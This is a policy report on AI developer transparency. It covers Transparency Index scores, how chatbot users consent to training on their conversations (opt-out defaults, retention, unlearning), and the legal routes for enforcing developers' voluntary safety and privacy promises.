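A regular comparison can spread that work over many companies. Researchers from Stanford and other American universities published the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to show which developers, and which parts of the industry, were becoming more or less open. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.)

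The Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, including data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. One indicator is whether the company has published how much computing power it used in the final training run.

Two researchers score every indicator separately and settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,300 scores before discussion. Each company then sees its provisional result and may dispute it, clarify an answer or disclose new information. These responses raised scores by almost ten points on average in 2025.

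A company can score highly without behaving well, because it earns points for disclosure. Describing poor working conditions for its data labellers can earn the same point as describing good ones. Disclosing an organisation chart counts as much as disclosing the results of risk tests. The researchers rely on company reports and public documents, so they can judge whether an answer is specific enough but usually cannot confirm that it is true. Companies can also earn some points by explaining that they lack the information and naming who holds it.

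The researchers disclose their own ties to industry. The Stanford centre that runs the Index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer in 2025. One of the lead researchers joined Google that October, after the team had finalised the scores. Wan and colleagues say the partnerships did not influence the scoring.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
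| Who compiled the information | Researchers | Developers | Developers for seven, researchers for six |
| Mean score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Lowest score | 12 | 33 | 14 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in any edition. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last place in 2025 with 14. The mean that year was 40.69, though some summaries give it as 40.

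In 2025, companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, earning 15 per cent of the available points on average. They averaged 25 per cent for data on usage, 26 per cent for computing power and 29 per cent for the model's impact. They did much better on their acceptable-use policies, which set rules for customers, averaging 69 per cent.

### The case for keeping some details secret

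Amazon told the researchers that it does not publicly disclose the information behind 33 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic repeated a one-sentence reason for withholding information on 27, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google withheld information on 30 and gave more specific reasons for some of them, so critics can at least examine those reasons individually.

One of Google's reasons for limiting disclosure is the risk of data poisoning. An attacker who knows where a developer gets its training data could plant misleading or harmful material there for the next model to learn from. Google also argues that details that seem harmless on their own can be revealing in combination. A rival, or someone looking for weaknesses to exploit, could work out much of Google's method from a model's training compute, size, architecture and data sources.

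IBM and Writer nevertheless published their training compute, energy use and costs. IBM put the cost of one Granite model at about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. These disclosures show that a company can collect and release such figures, but a frontier developer might lose more by doing so, because rivals have more to gain by copying the most advanced models. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most of it.

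Security is a good reason to withhold some details, but not to withhold everything. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues believe that a company gives up little or no security by answering at the level of detail they ask for. For example, a developer can disclose that it restricts access to its weights without revealing how to get around the restrictions.

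The risk of lawsuits gives developers another reason for secrecy, especially about training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and a developer that lists the books in its training set may help future plaintiffs. Authors would probably consider this the best reason to demand such a list.

A developer can disclose information to selected parties without publishing it. In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to give their home governments more detailed information that they could not make public. An auditor could also inspect the training records and publish only a conclusion.

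### Why the average fell in 2025

The Index's mean score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the companies scored changed. The five developers that left after 2024 had averaged about 63 that year, while the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49.

Even the six-point fall may exaggerate the change in behaviour. Only nine indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and revised, split or merged older ones to produce the other 36, often asking for more specific information than before. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Mistral's score dropped by 37 points, partly because anyone could download its main 2024 model but not its main 2025 model.

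The average score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by only about two points, but IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI 14.

Some companies became more secretive, which is clearer from their individual answers than from the averages. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used but no longer the number. New scoring rules cannot explain these changes, because the companies had previously disclosed the same information.

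The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third company said this kind of transparency did not suit companies that serve businesses, although the three highest scorers all serve businesses.

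The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues published it in a journal in 2026, but no 2026 edition seems to have come out by early December. The 2025 scores therefore describe models such as Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4, which their developers have since replaced.

### Whether scoring made companies publish more

The rise in 2024 is a better test of the Index's influence because the researchers kept the same 100 indicators and standards. Bommasani and colleagues asked 19 developers for reports, and the 14 that supplied them disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of this information concerned the human labour used to prepare data, the computing power used for training, and how companies enforce their rules for users.

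The Index clearly prompted these disclosures, since the information first appeared in reports that companies wrote for it. AI21 Labs' score rose by 50 points in about six months, although the researchers assessed the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. The request had less effect on OpenAI, whose score rose by one point between two assessments of GPT-4.

It is less clear that publishing scores in 2023 caused much of the improvement. IBM, Writer and Mistral were not in the 2023 edition, yet they scored 64, 56 and 55 in 2024, close to the mean of 58. If shame over a poor earlier score had caused most of the improvement, these newcomers should have scored lower. Asking companies 100 precise questions may have had a larger effect. Before 2024 the researchers searched the web for answers, so some of the rise in scores may also reflect information that their search missed.

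Companies that agreed to write a report may have been planning to disclose more anyway, and the study had no comparison group of similar developers that received no request. The 2025 results suggest that this concern is justified. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled. But the first group also scored higher on six indicators that writing a report could hardly have improved, such as whether the company had released its model weights (an average of 4.6 points out of six, compared with 3.5).

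Bommasani and colleagues accept that it is difficult to establish why companies change their behaviour, and say only that the Index "likely contributes" to greater openness. The evidence supports this limited claim. The Index prompted many companies to publish facts in 2024 that they might otherwise have kept to themselves. This did not become a lasting habit, since half as many companies wrote reports the next year and some withdrew facts they had previously shared.

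### Why the largest developers stay in the middle

In 2025, five members of the Frontier Model Forum received middling scores, from Anthropic's 46 to Meta's 31. OpenAI and Anthropic received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a very high one. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

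Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Large companies earn points because they have the staff to write detailed policies for users, but lose points because they have valuable training methods to protect. Together, these effects would put a company near the middle even if nobody there cared about its rank. Prominent developers can also land at the bottom, as xAI did with a score of 14. The pattern is also recent. Among the six companies that have appeared in every edition, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, and last and second-to-last in 2025.

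Differences in customers probably explain some of the gap between the middle and top scores. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which take on legal and commercial risk when they build on a model and so have reason to ask how its developer made it. A person choosing a chatbot has little use for a list of data sources. But Amazon also counts as a business supplier in the Index and scored only 39, so business customers do not always get the information they want.

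Leaders of the largest developers now say they favour openness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company wanted to "be extremely transparent", and Dario Amodei wrote the same month that the public deserves to know what is going on. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) proposes that developers start by publishing how much compute they used to train each model. They already have the number, so they would not need to spend months setting up a new reporting system.

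Publishing training compute figures would put each developer at less of a competitive disadvantage if all the leading companies did so on the same day, because each would learn about the others. The companies could agree to this in a joint pledge, but none of the September accord's four layers mentions training compute.

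## How users consent to training on their conversations

The September accord also leaves out people's conversations with chatbots. Developers can train later models on these conversations, and each company sets its own terms for doing so within the limits of privacy law. Those limits are loose in the United States. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told PolitiFact that Americans have no standardised legal right to opt out of AI training, because no federal rules cover it. Most users have to rely on a company's promise to respect a setting.

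### What makes consent count

The usual definition of consent comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and the person must express it through a clear act. They must also be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it.

Consent is informed if users know what the company will do with a conversation before they type it. Companies usually explain this in a privacy policy, which few people read. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, cites a British study in which 76 per cent of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. A short notice on the screen can inform users better than a policy. Of the five chatbots that Christakis compared, only Google's Gemini prominently warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a human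 reviewer to see.

Consent is specific if users can agree to one use of their data without agreeing to others. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes one setting, Keep activity, that controls chat history, training and access to some connected services. OpenAI has separate controls for ChatGPT conversations, voice recordings and the working environments of Codex, its coding agent. These allow more specific consent, but a user who wants to refuse everything has to find several controls.

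Consent is freely given if users lose little by refusing. Gemini users who turn off Keep activity lose the history of their new chats and the connection to Google's email and document services. Some will leave the setting on for convenience, even if they would rather not contribute to training. OpenAI and Anthropic let users refuse training and keep their chat history.

An opt-out default, under which a company uses people's data unless they act to stop it, does not meet the requirement that people consent through a clear act. Someone who does nothing may agree, may not care or may never have seen the setting. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.

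European law does not always require consent, however. A company can instead claim a "legitimate interest" in using the data, provided that people's rights do not outweigh it. Google relies on this basis to train on typed chats by default, but it asks for consent before training on voice and live video recordings. A training switch may therefore look like a request for consent even when the company is not relying on consent as its legal basis.

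### What six developers' policies disclosed in 2025

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI described their use of consumer chats. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy in May 2025, followed its links to documents about the chatbot, and opened accounts to find any further notices. They collected 28 documents and coded them by hand, mainly against the California Consumer Privacy Act. The Act gives Californians several rights over their personal information, including the rights to see, correct and delete it, but does not prohibit companies from collecting it.

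All six companies appeared to train on chats by default after Anthropic changed its policy that September. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. King and colleagues relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might use interactions to improve its AI models.

Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, but for three years if human reviewers had read them. Meta's policy allowed it to keep information for as long as it needed to provide its products, meet legal obligations or protect its own and others' interests.

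King and colleagues also concluded that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Only Google's policy addressed this directly, allowing training on the chats of teenagers who opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because the companies accepted users from the age of 13 and did not mention treating children's chats differently. The inference about Amazon is particularly weak, since a comparison in the same paper lists Amazon as not allowing teenagers to have accounts. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, but it did not check users' ages when they opened an account.

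A user would have struggled to learn all this. OpenAI's practices alone were spread over six documents, and most companies disclosed some uses of chats only in secondary policies or help pages. Only Microsoft described removing identifying details, such as names and phone numbers, before training. Other companies may have done the same without mentioning it, but the study relied on company documents and could not verify actual practices.

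### Why business customers get different terms

When a company buys a chatbot for its staff, their conversations are usually excluded from training by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that organisations are opted out unless they explicitly choose to share. Anthropic and Microsoft also keep business conversations out of ordinary training.

Businesses can make a ban on training a condition of a large purchase, bargaining power that an individual lacks. A law firm or bank enters its clients' confidential information as well as its own, and may be breaking a contract or the law if the developer reuses it. Under European law, when a developer handles data on a business customer's behalf, the customer is legally responsible for the data and the developer may use it only as instructed.

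Paying for an account does not by itself keep a user's conversations out of training. OpenAI's training default covers Plus and Pro subscribers, and Anthropic's consumer terms cover its Max plan, though King and colleagues describe a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy by default. If an employee pastes the same document into a personal account and a work account, the personal copy may therefore be used for training while the work copy is excluded.

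### Settings in late 2026

Microsoft released a new Copilot app on 18 August 2026 and promises not to train foundation models on users' prompts, responses or files from it. It still trains on consumer chats from the older app by default, but excludes several groups, including users in Brazil, South Korea and four other countries.

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* sets out the current terms for ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* sets out those for Claude. The information on Meta and Amazon is older and may be out of date. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta would begin training on European users' public posts and chatbot conversations in May 2025 and would let them opt out.

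| Product | Trains on chats by default? | How a user can refuse | Main exceptions to a refusal | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Pro) | Yes | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" or use a temporary chat | Rated conversations; voice and Codex have separate controls | 4 November 2026 |
| Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | Yes | Turn off "Help Improve our AI models" or use an incognito chat | Rated conversations; chats flagged by safety systems | 29 August 2026 |
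| Gemini | Yes for text; no for voice and live video recordings | Turn off Keep activity or use a temporary chat | Chats sent with feedback; earlier chats that reviewers have read | 26 October 2026 |
| Copilot, new app | No, for foundation models | Not needed | The promise covers foundation models only | From 18 August 2026 |
| Meta AI | Yes | None in the United States; an opt-out in Europe | Not clear | November 2025 (US); April 2025 (Europe) |
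| Nova (Amazon) | Apparently | None given in Amazon's policies | Not clear | May 2025 |

A user can trigger some of these exceptions by accident. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Christakis found that at least two of the five providers he studied let a single click override an opt-out without warning. Even when the main setting is off, OpenAI may also use content from sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive work, to strengthen safeguards against cyberattacks.

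### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic was the last of the six to train on consumer chats by default. Until September 2025, its policy allowed training on them only if a user had "explicitly opted in". On 28 August, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented new terms as giving users a choice. Users could already choose to share their chats, and the new terms made sharing the default for those who did not opt out.

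The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a pop-up shown to existing Claude users, with a large black "Accept" button and, below it, a smaller switch for training that was already turned on. Users who clicked "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to let Anthropic train on their new chats and any old chats they resumed. A faint "Not now" option let users postpone the decision. Anthropic moved the deadline for deciding from 28 September to 8 October, after which users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

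The same switch also determined how long Anthropic kept conversations. The period rose from 30 days to five years for people who allowed training, and stayed at 30 days for those who refused. This made consent less specific, because nobody could agree to training and keep the shorter period. But the new terms shortened the period for feedback, from ten years under a 2024 policy to five.

Anthropic said it wanted the data because real conversations would help its safety systems detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless chats, and would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It said the longer retention period would support both.

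Anthropic did well to notify users directly, let them refuse without losing features, and exclude old chats from training unless their owners reopened them. Its choice to turn the training setting on by default is harder to defend. The Decoder argues that this fails the GDPR's test for consent, because a pre-ticked box does not count. That objection applies only if Anthropic needed consent, but Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, points out that the revised policy also cites a legitimate interest in making sure that AI benefits society. If a regulator accepted that basis for training, the design of the pop-up would matter less than whether users' rights outweighed the company's interest.

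Someone who chose Claude in 2024 because it required an opt-in for training could not hold Anthropic to that rule for future conversations. The user could still refuse, but only after noticing the switch.

### How much defaults and notices change the result

Experiments on other kinds of consent suggest that the default setting has a large effect. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they wanted to hear about others. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, 48 per cent agreed. When they had to tick a box to avoid contact, 96 per cent left it empty. The wording also differed, so the default may not explain the whole gap. If chatbot users behaved in the same way, the design of the question would determine whether about half of them consented to training.

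Design also affects how many people consent when they have to answer a notice. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested different pop-ups asking permission for online tracking on 40 volunteers. Removing the option to refuse from the first screen raised the consent rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting more detailed choices there lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The exact figures are uncertain with so few volunteers, but they are consistent with a much larger field experiment. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website and concluded that fewer than 0.1 per cent would actively agree to third-party tracking if each purpose had a separate, unticked box.

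The experiments are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size, because these percentages do not carry over directly to chatbots. People see tracking notices many times a day and gain little by agreeing, while a regular user of Claude may want the next version to be better. A chatbot conversation can also be far more private than a browsing record, which might make people more careful.

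Developers know how many users have turned training off and could publish the missing figures, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all leave them out of their accounts of the settings. Anthropic's figures would be especially informative, because every active consumer had to answer the same pop-up within six weeks. Comparing them with the share of users who had opted in under the old policy would show how much the new default increased participation.

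King and colleagues also object to how companies word the choice. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", which presents refusal as a failure to help others. A neutral label would describe what the company does, for example "Allow OpenAI to train on my chats".

### One conversation, from typing to training

Suppose a woman with a personal Claude subscription pastes in a hospital letter about her father and asks what it means. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and its related help pages make it possible to trace where she can still withdraw:

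1. Before typing, she can turn training off or open an incognito chat. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if her training setting is on.
2. After she sends the message, automated safety systems check it. If they flag the chat as a violation of the usage policy, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. It may also use it to train its safety systems, whatever she has chosen.
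3. If she rates the answer, Anthropic keeps the data associated with her feedback for five years and may use it for training.
4. While the chat remains in her history, she can delete it. It disappears from the history at once and from the company's storage within 30 days, and Anthropic will not train future models on it. Turning training off also excludes her stored chats from future training.
5. If she has allowed training, Anthropic removes the link to her user ID and uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive details. A filter might remove her father's name but leave a rare illness and the name of a small town, which could be enough for a neighbour to recognise him.
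6. Once a training run has started, she can no longer take the chat out of it.
7. The finished model keeps whatever it learned from the chat, even if she later closes her account.

Users can keep their conversations out of a training run only until it begins. Anthropic's help pages give no dates for these runs, so users cannot tell how long they have.

When a ChatGPT user opts out of training, OpenAI promises not to train on their new conversations, but the promise does not cover old ones. At Google, a human reviewer may already have read a user's chat before the user deletes it. Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account, which protects the user's identity, but it keeps them for up to three years even if the user deletes their activity.

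### Why deletion does not reach a trained model

A language model does not keep conversations as separate files that someone could find and erase. Training adjusts the model's weights in a long series of small steps. At each step the software measures the model's errors on a batch of text and changes the weights to reduce them. In simplified form:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

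The gradient is a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It depends on the current batch and the old weights, which depend on every earlier batch. One conversation therefore affects its own step and, very slightly, all the steps that follow. The developer cannot undo this by subtracting the original change, because the later steps would also have been different without the conversation.

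The most reliable way to remove a deleted conversation's influence from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it, but doing this for one user is far too expensive with a frontier model. Researchers are developing cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. Proving that such a method has removed every trace is difficult, because a model that stops repeating a fact in answer to one question may still reveal it in answer to another. Regulators can go further and order companies to delete algorithms as well as the personal data behind them. King and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has required this of three companies, but none was a large developer of language models.

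In most cases, the remaining influence of a single chat is probably tiny. But models can repeat passages from their training data. Christakis cites work from Stanford and Yale in which researchers got leading models to reproduce thousands of words. Text that appears in many copies is easier to extract than a private conversation that appears once. King and colleagues describe the risk from any one piece of data as practically impossible to isolate, but not zero.

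Deleting a chat is still worthwhile because it stops the company from using the stored copy again and limits what a thief could take. However, the chat may still influence later models, because a developer may train a new model partly on text generated by an older model that learned from the chat.

### People who never agreed

The training data includes information about the woman's father, who never agreed to its use. His daughter can consent to the use of her own words, but she has no clear authority to release his medical history. Google asks Gemini users to upload only material they have the rights and permissions to use, which leaves users responsible for getting permission. When someone asks Gemini to summarise an email from a named contact, Google relies on legitimate interest to process the contact's data. The contact usually will not know about this and so cannot object.

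Agents make this more common because an agent with access to an inbox can read messages from hundreds of people. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a product that runs in Meta's cloud and is meant to act more proactively and for longer than an ordinary chatbot. A user who grants such an agent access cannot foresee everything it will later read or send, so that permission can hardly be specific.

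Developers differ in how much data from connected services and agents they use for training. Anthropic does not train on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless it is copied into the conversation, but it may use data from Claude for Chrome, its browser agent. Google's Gemini can use its remote browser only if the Keep activity setting is on, so users who want that feature must also accept training. Gemini takes screenshots when it operates apps on an Android phone. If Keep activity is on, reviewers may see these screenshots and Google may use them to improve its services.

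Once an agent sends information to a shop or an airline, the developer no longer controls that information. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, Anthropic accepts no responsibility for how outside services handle data that Claude sends them with the user's permission. Opting out of training at Anthropic would not affect the shop or airline's copy.

A court can also override the terms a user accepted, including a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT records that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The New York Times and other publishers wanted the records as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected, and the duty to preserve new records ended that September. No privacy setting would have protected a consumer's conversations during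 those months. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping fewer records.

Training on conversations can affect people who have no connection to any user. King and colleagues point out that models trained on enough personal data can infer things about people who have never used them. If a million people describe how their spending changed before a divorce, a model may learn to recognise the pattern in someone who never mentioned a marriage. That person's refusal to share would have made almost no difference. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose a fact about themselves make it possible to infer it about everyone else.

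Individual consent cannot solve that problem, however well a company designs the form. Limits on how anyone may use a model, such as a ban on inferring a person's health for insurance purposes, would protect non-users more directly. Public pressure can also work after a company releases a tool. In July 2026, Meta dropped an Instagram image tool after three days, PPC Land reported. The tool had drawn on people's accounts without any action by the account owners.

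### The case for an opt-out default

Developers argue that real conversations improve their products in ways that other data cannot. Public web text contains few examples of a confused user correcting a chatbot's mistake. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* cited colloquial phrases and local references, which its models could learn from people who used them. If only enthusiasts opted in, a model might learn mostly from programmers and become worse at understanding everyone else.

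There is also a public-goods argument for an opt-out default. One person's chats make no noticeable difference to a model, so even people who are happy to share have little reason to look for the setting to opt in. Everyone may then end up with a worse product than most would have chosen. An opt-out default collects data from people who would have agreed if asked, and still lets those who object refuse. The risk to any one person is low if the company removes identifying details and the model rarely repeats a conversation.

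Users tend to keep the default setting, even when they would have chosen differently if asked. If the default excludes a willing user, the developer loses a few training examples and can ask again. But if it includes an unwilling user, neither the user nor the developer can remove the conversation from a finished model. This difference favours asking before training, especially on conversations about health, legal or family matters.

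The safety argument is also weaker than it first appears, because Anthropic can already use flagged conversations to improve its safety systems when a user has turned training off. It may still need ordinary chats to learn what harmless use looks like, but that would not require every consenting user to contribute everything for five years. In explaining their policies to users, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI estimates how much consumer chats improve its models. Without an estimate, outsiders cannot weigh the benefit against the loss of privacy.

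Microsoft's new terms suggest that a large company can offer a consumer chatbot without training foundation models on its users' chats. But Microsoft can also use other developers' models, so its example is weaker evidence that a company that depends on its own models could do the same.

### Asking first, and sealing sensitive chats

King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in for training and to bar companies from enrolling children by default. They also recommend filtering personal details from chats automatically. An opt-in would satisfy the requirement for a clear act, but the experiments on defaults suggest that it could sharply reduce the data developers receive.

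A question with no preselected answer would be a compromise. Anthropic already required its users to respond to a pop-up before continuing. It could have shown two buttons of equal size, "Allow training" and "Do not allow training", with neither selected. People who wanted to help would not have had to search for a setting, and leaving a default unchanged would not have counted as agreement. Some users would still click without reading, so the question itself would need to mention the five-year retention period.

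Christakis proposes several changes that would keep the current default. Companies would let users make separate choices about chat history, retention and training, and clicking a feedback button would no longer override an opt-out. Neither change would require new technology. For example, after a thumbs-down, a developer could ask "Share this conversation for training?" and record only the rating if the user declined.

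His main proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health and mental health. The company would not use sealed conversations for advertising, or for training except in narrow safety cases defined in advance. It would delete them quickly by default and let staff read them only in exceptional cases, with a record of each access. The chatbot could still remember a patient's earlier questions, but would keep that memory separate from the patient's other chats. Existing temporary chats offer less, because they discard the history that a person with a long illness may need and still allow some staff access.

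The sealed mode would be harder to use than it sounds because people don't keep subjects separate. Someone may begin by asking for help with a spreadsheet and mention a miscarriage twenty minutes later. The chatbot could then offer to seal the conversation, but it would first have to recognise the subject, and the company would already have stored the earlier messages. Sealing all chats by default would avoid this, but the company would lose most of the training data.

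Users would also need some assurance that limits on the use of their conversations worked. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, processes AI requests on servers designed so that Apple cannot read or keep them. Christakis cites it as evidence that companies can enforce such limits technically, and suggests that outside certification or a regulator's seal could confirm that they do. An auditor could test ordinary opt-outs more cheaply by opening consumer accounts, turning training off, typing in distinctive invented sentences and later searching the company's training data for them. Finding one would prove that the opt-out had failed, but finding none would be reassuring only if the auditor had access to all the data.

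## What happens when a developer breaks a promise

An auditor who found a planted sentence in a company's training data would have proof of a broken promise, but the proof alone would cost the company nothing. Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime offers a simple way to think about what happens next. A purely self-interested developer keeps a promise if:

cost of keeping it < probability of detection × loss if detected

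Suppose a developer has promised to finish certain safety tests before every release. For its newest model, the tests would delay the launch by a month and cost $40 million in profit. If the company skips them, outsiders have a one-in-four chance of finding out. If the only consequence is a $1 million fine, the expected loss from skipping the tests is $250,000, so the company skips them. The fine would have to exceed $160 million to change its decision.

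The necessary loss would fall to $80 million if an audit raised the chance of detection to one in two, and rise to $400 million if secrecy cut that chance to one in ten. Lost business could serve as the penalty instead of a fine. If the company would lose $300 million of business once customers learned of the breach, its expected loss at the original one-in-four chance of detection would be $75 million, and it would run the tests even if no law required them.

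The $1 million figure is the actual maximum fine for one violation by a large developer under SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A developer counts as large if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum fine is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue, or about 17 hours of sales. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025 and takes in $1 million in about 80 seconds. A court could find several violations in one case, but the company in the example would need to expect more than 160 of them for the fines to deter it.

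The formula leaves out the people inside a company who would keep a promise at a loss. It also assumes that the company can pay for any harm it causes, which is false for the worst outcomes. Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the threat of having to pay for harm afterwards deters it too little from risks on that scale.

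### Ways to enforce a voluntary promise

The September accord carries no penalty of its own, but other laws and the market can still make a broken promise expensive.

| Route | Who can act | What they have to show | Use against frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal deception law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Investigation under way; apparently no case over a safety pledge |
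| State consumer and nuisance law | State attorneys general | A misleading, unfair or unlawful practice, or unreasonable interference with a public right | Florida and California have sued OpenAI |
| Contract | The other party | A binding term, a breach and usually a loss | OpenAI has a binding agreement with California; apparently no judgment over a safety promise |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, and in many cases intent or recklessness | Apparently not over a safety pledge |
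| Other private suits | Users, victims and advocacy groups | Depends on the law; often a personal loss | Several suits are pending |
| Leaving | Customers and staff | Nothing | Researchers have resigned from OpenAI |

### When a broken promise is deception

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under a federal statute without proving that a company meant to deceive anyone. The difficulty is identifying a claim that was false and that mattered to consumers. "Safety is core to our mission" is much harder to disprove than "An independent firm audits our models."

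The FTC has already enforced a self-regulatory code against a company that is now a frontier developer. In 2012 it alleged that Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them with advertising cookies, then tracked them anyway. It also charged Google with misrepresenting its compliance with an advertising industry code that required members to disclose how they collected data. Google paid $22.5 million, about four hours of its revenue that year, without admitting the charges.

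Even this fine was possible only because Google had broken an earlier FTC order. A first deception often costs a company little under federal law, because the agency usually obtains only an order about future conduct. If the company disobeys that order, the agency can seek penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation.

An order to delete a model could cost a developer far more than a fine. The best-known example involves Everalbum, which told users of its photo app that it would apply face recognition only if they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned it on by default for most users and used their photos to train face-recognition software it offered to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with the photos, as well as photos from deactivated accounts.

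A frontier developer forced to delete a model could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs and all the products built on it. That loss would easily outweigh the $40 million in the example, even if detection were unlikely. But a developer would argue that deletion was out of proportion to the breach, because a few thousand wrongly included chats are a tiny part of a language model's training data, whereas Everalbum's software depended heavily on the disputed photos. The FTC has not tested that argument against a large developer of language models.

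Deception law also limits how a company can change a promise. Since its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the FTC has maintained that a company may not apply a weaker privacy policy to data it collected under a stronger one unless users agree. Anthropic's 2025 change to its training default would be hard to challenge on this ground, because it did not apply to old chats unless users resumed them.

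On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026). Subpoenas make detection more likely because a company can't simply decline to answer them, as it can a journalist's questions. However, the FTC's chairman also sits on the president's Super Intelligence Force, which negotiates the accord's deadlines with the same companies. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

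### State attorneys general and the OpenAI suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026 under its law against deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the company's marketing, including assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, with cases in which the chatbot allegedly encouraged suicide or helped people plan shootings. The state also objects to advertisements that didn't mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It wants a court to stop the practices and hold Altman liable for them.

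The break-in at Hugging Face in July led to a lawsuit over OpenAI's promises about internal testing. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened its own investigation, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued on 16 November.

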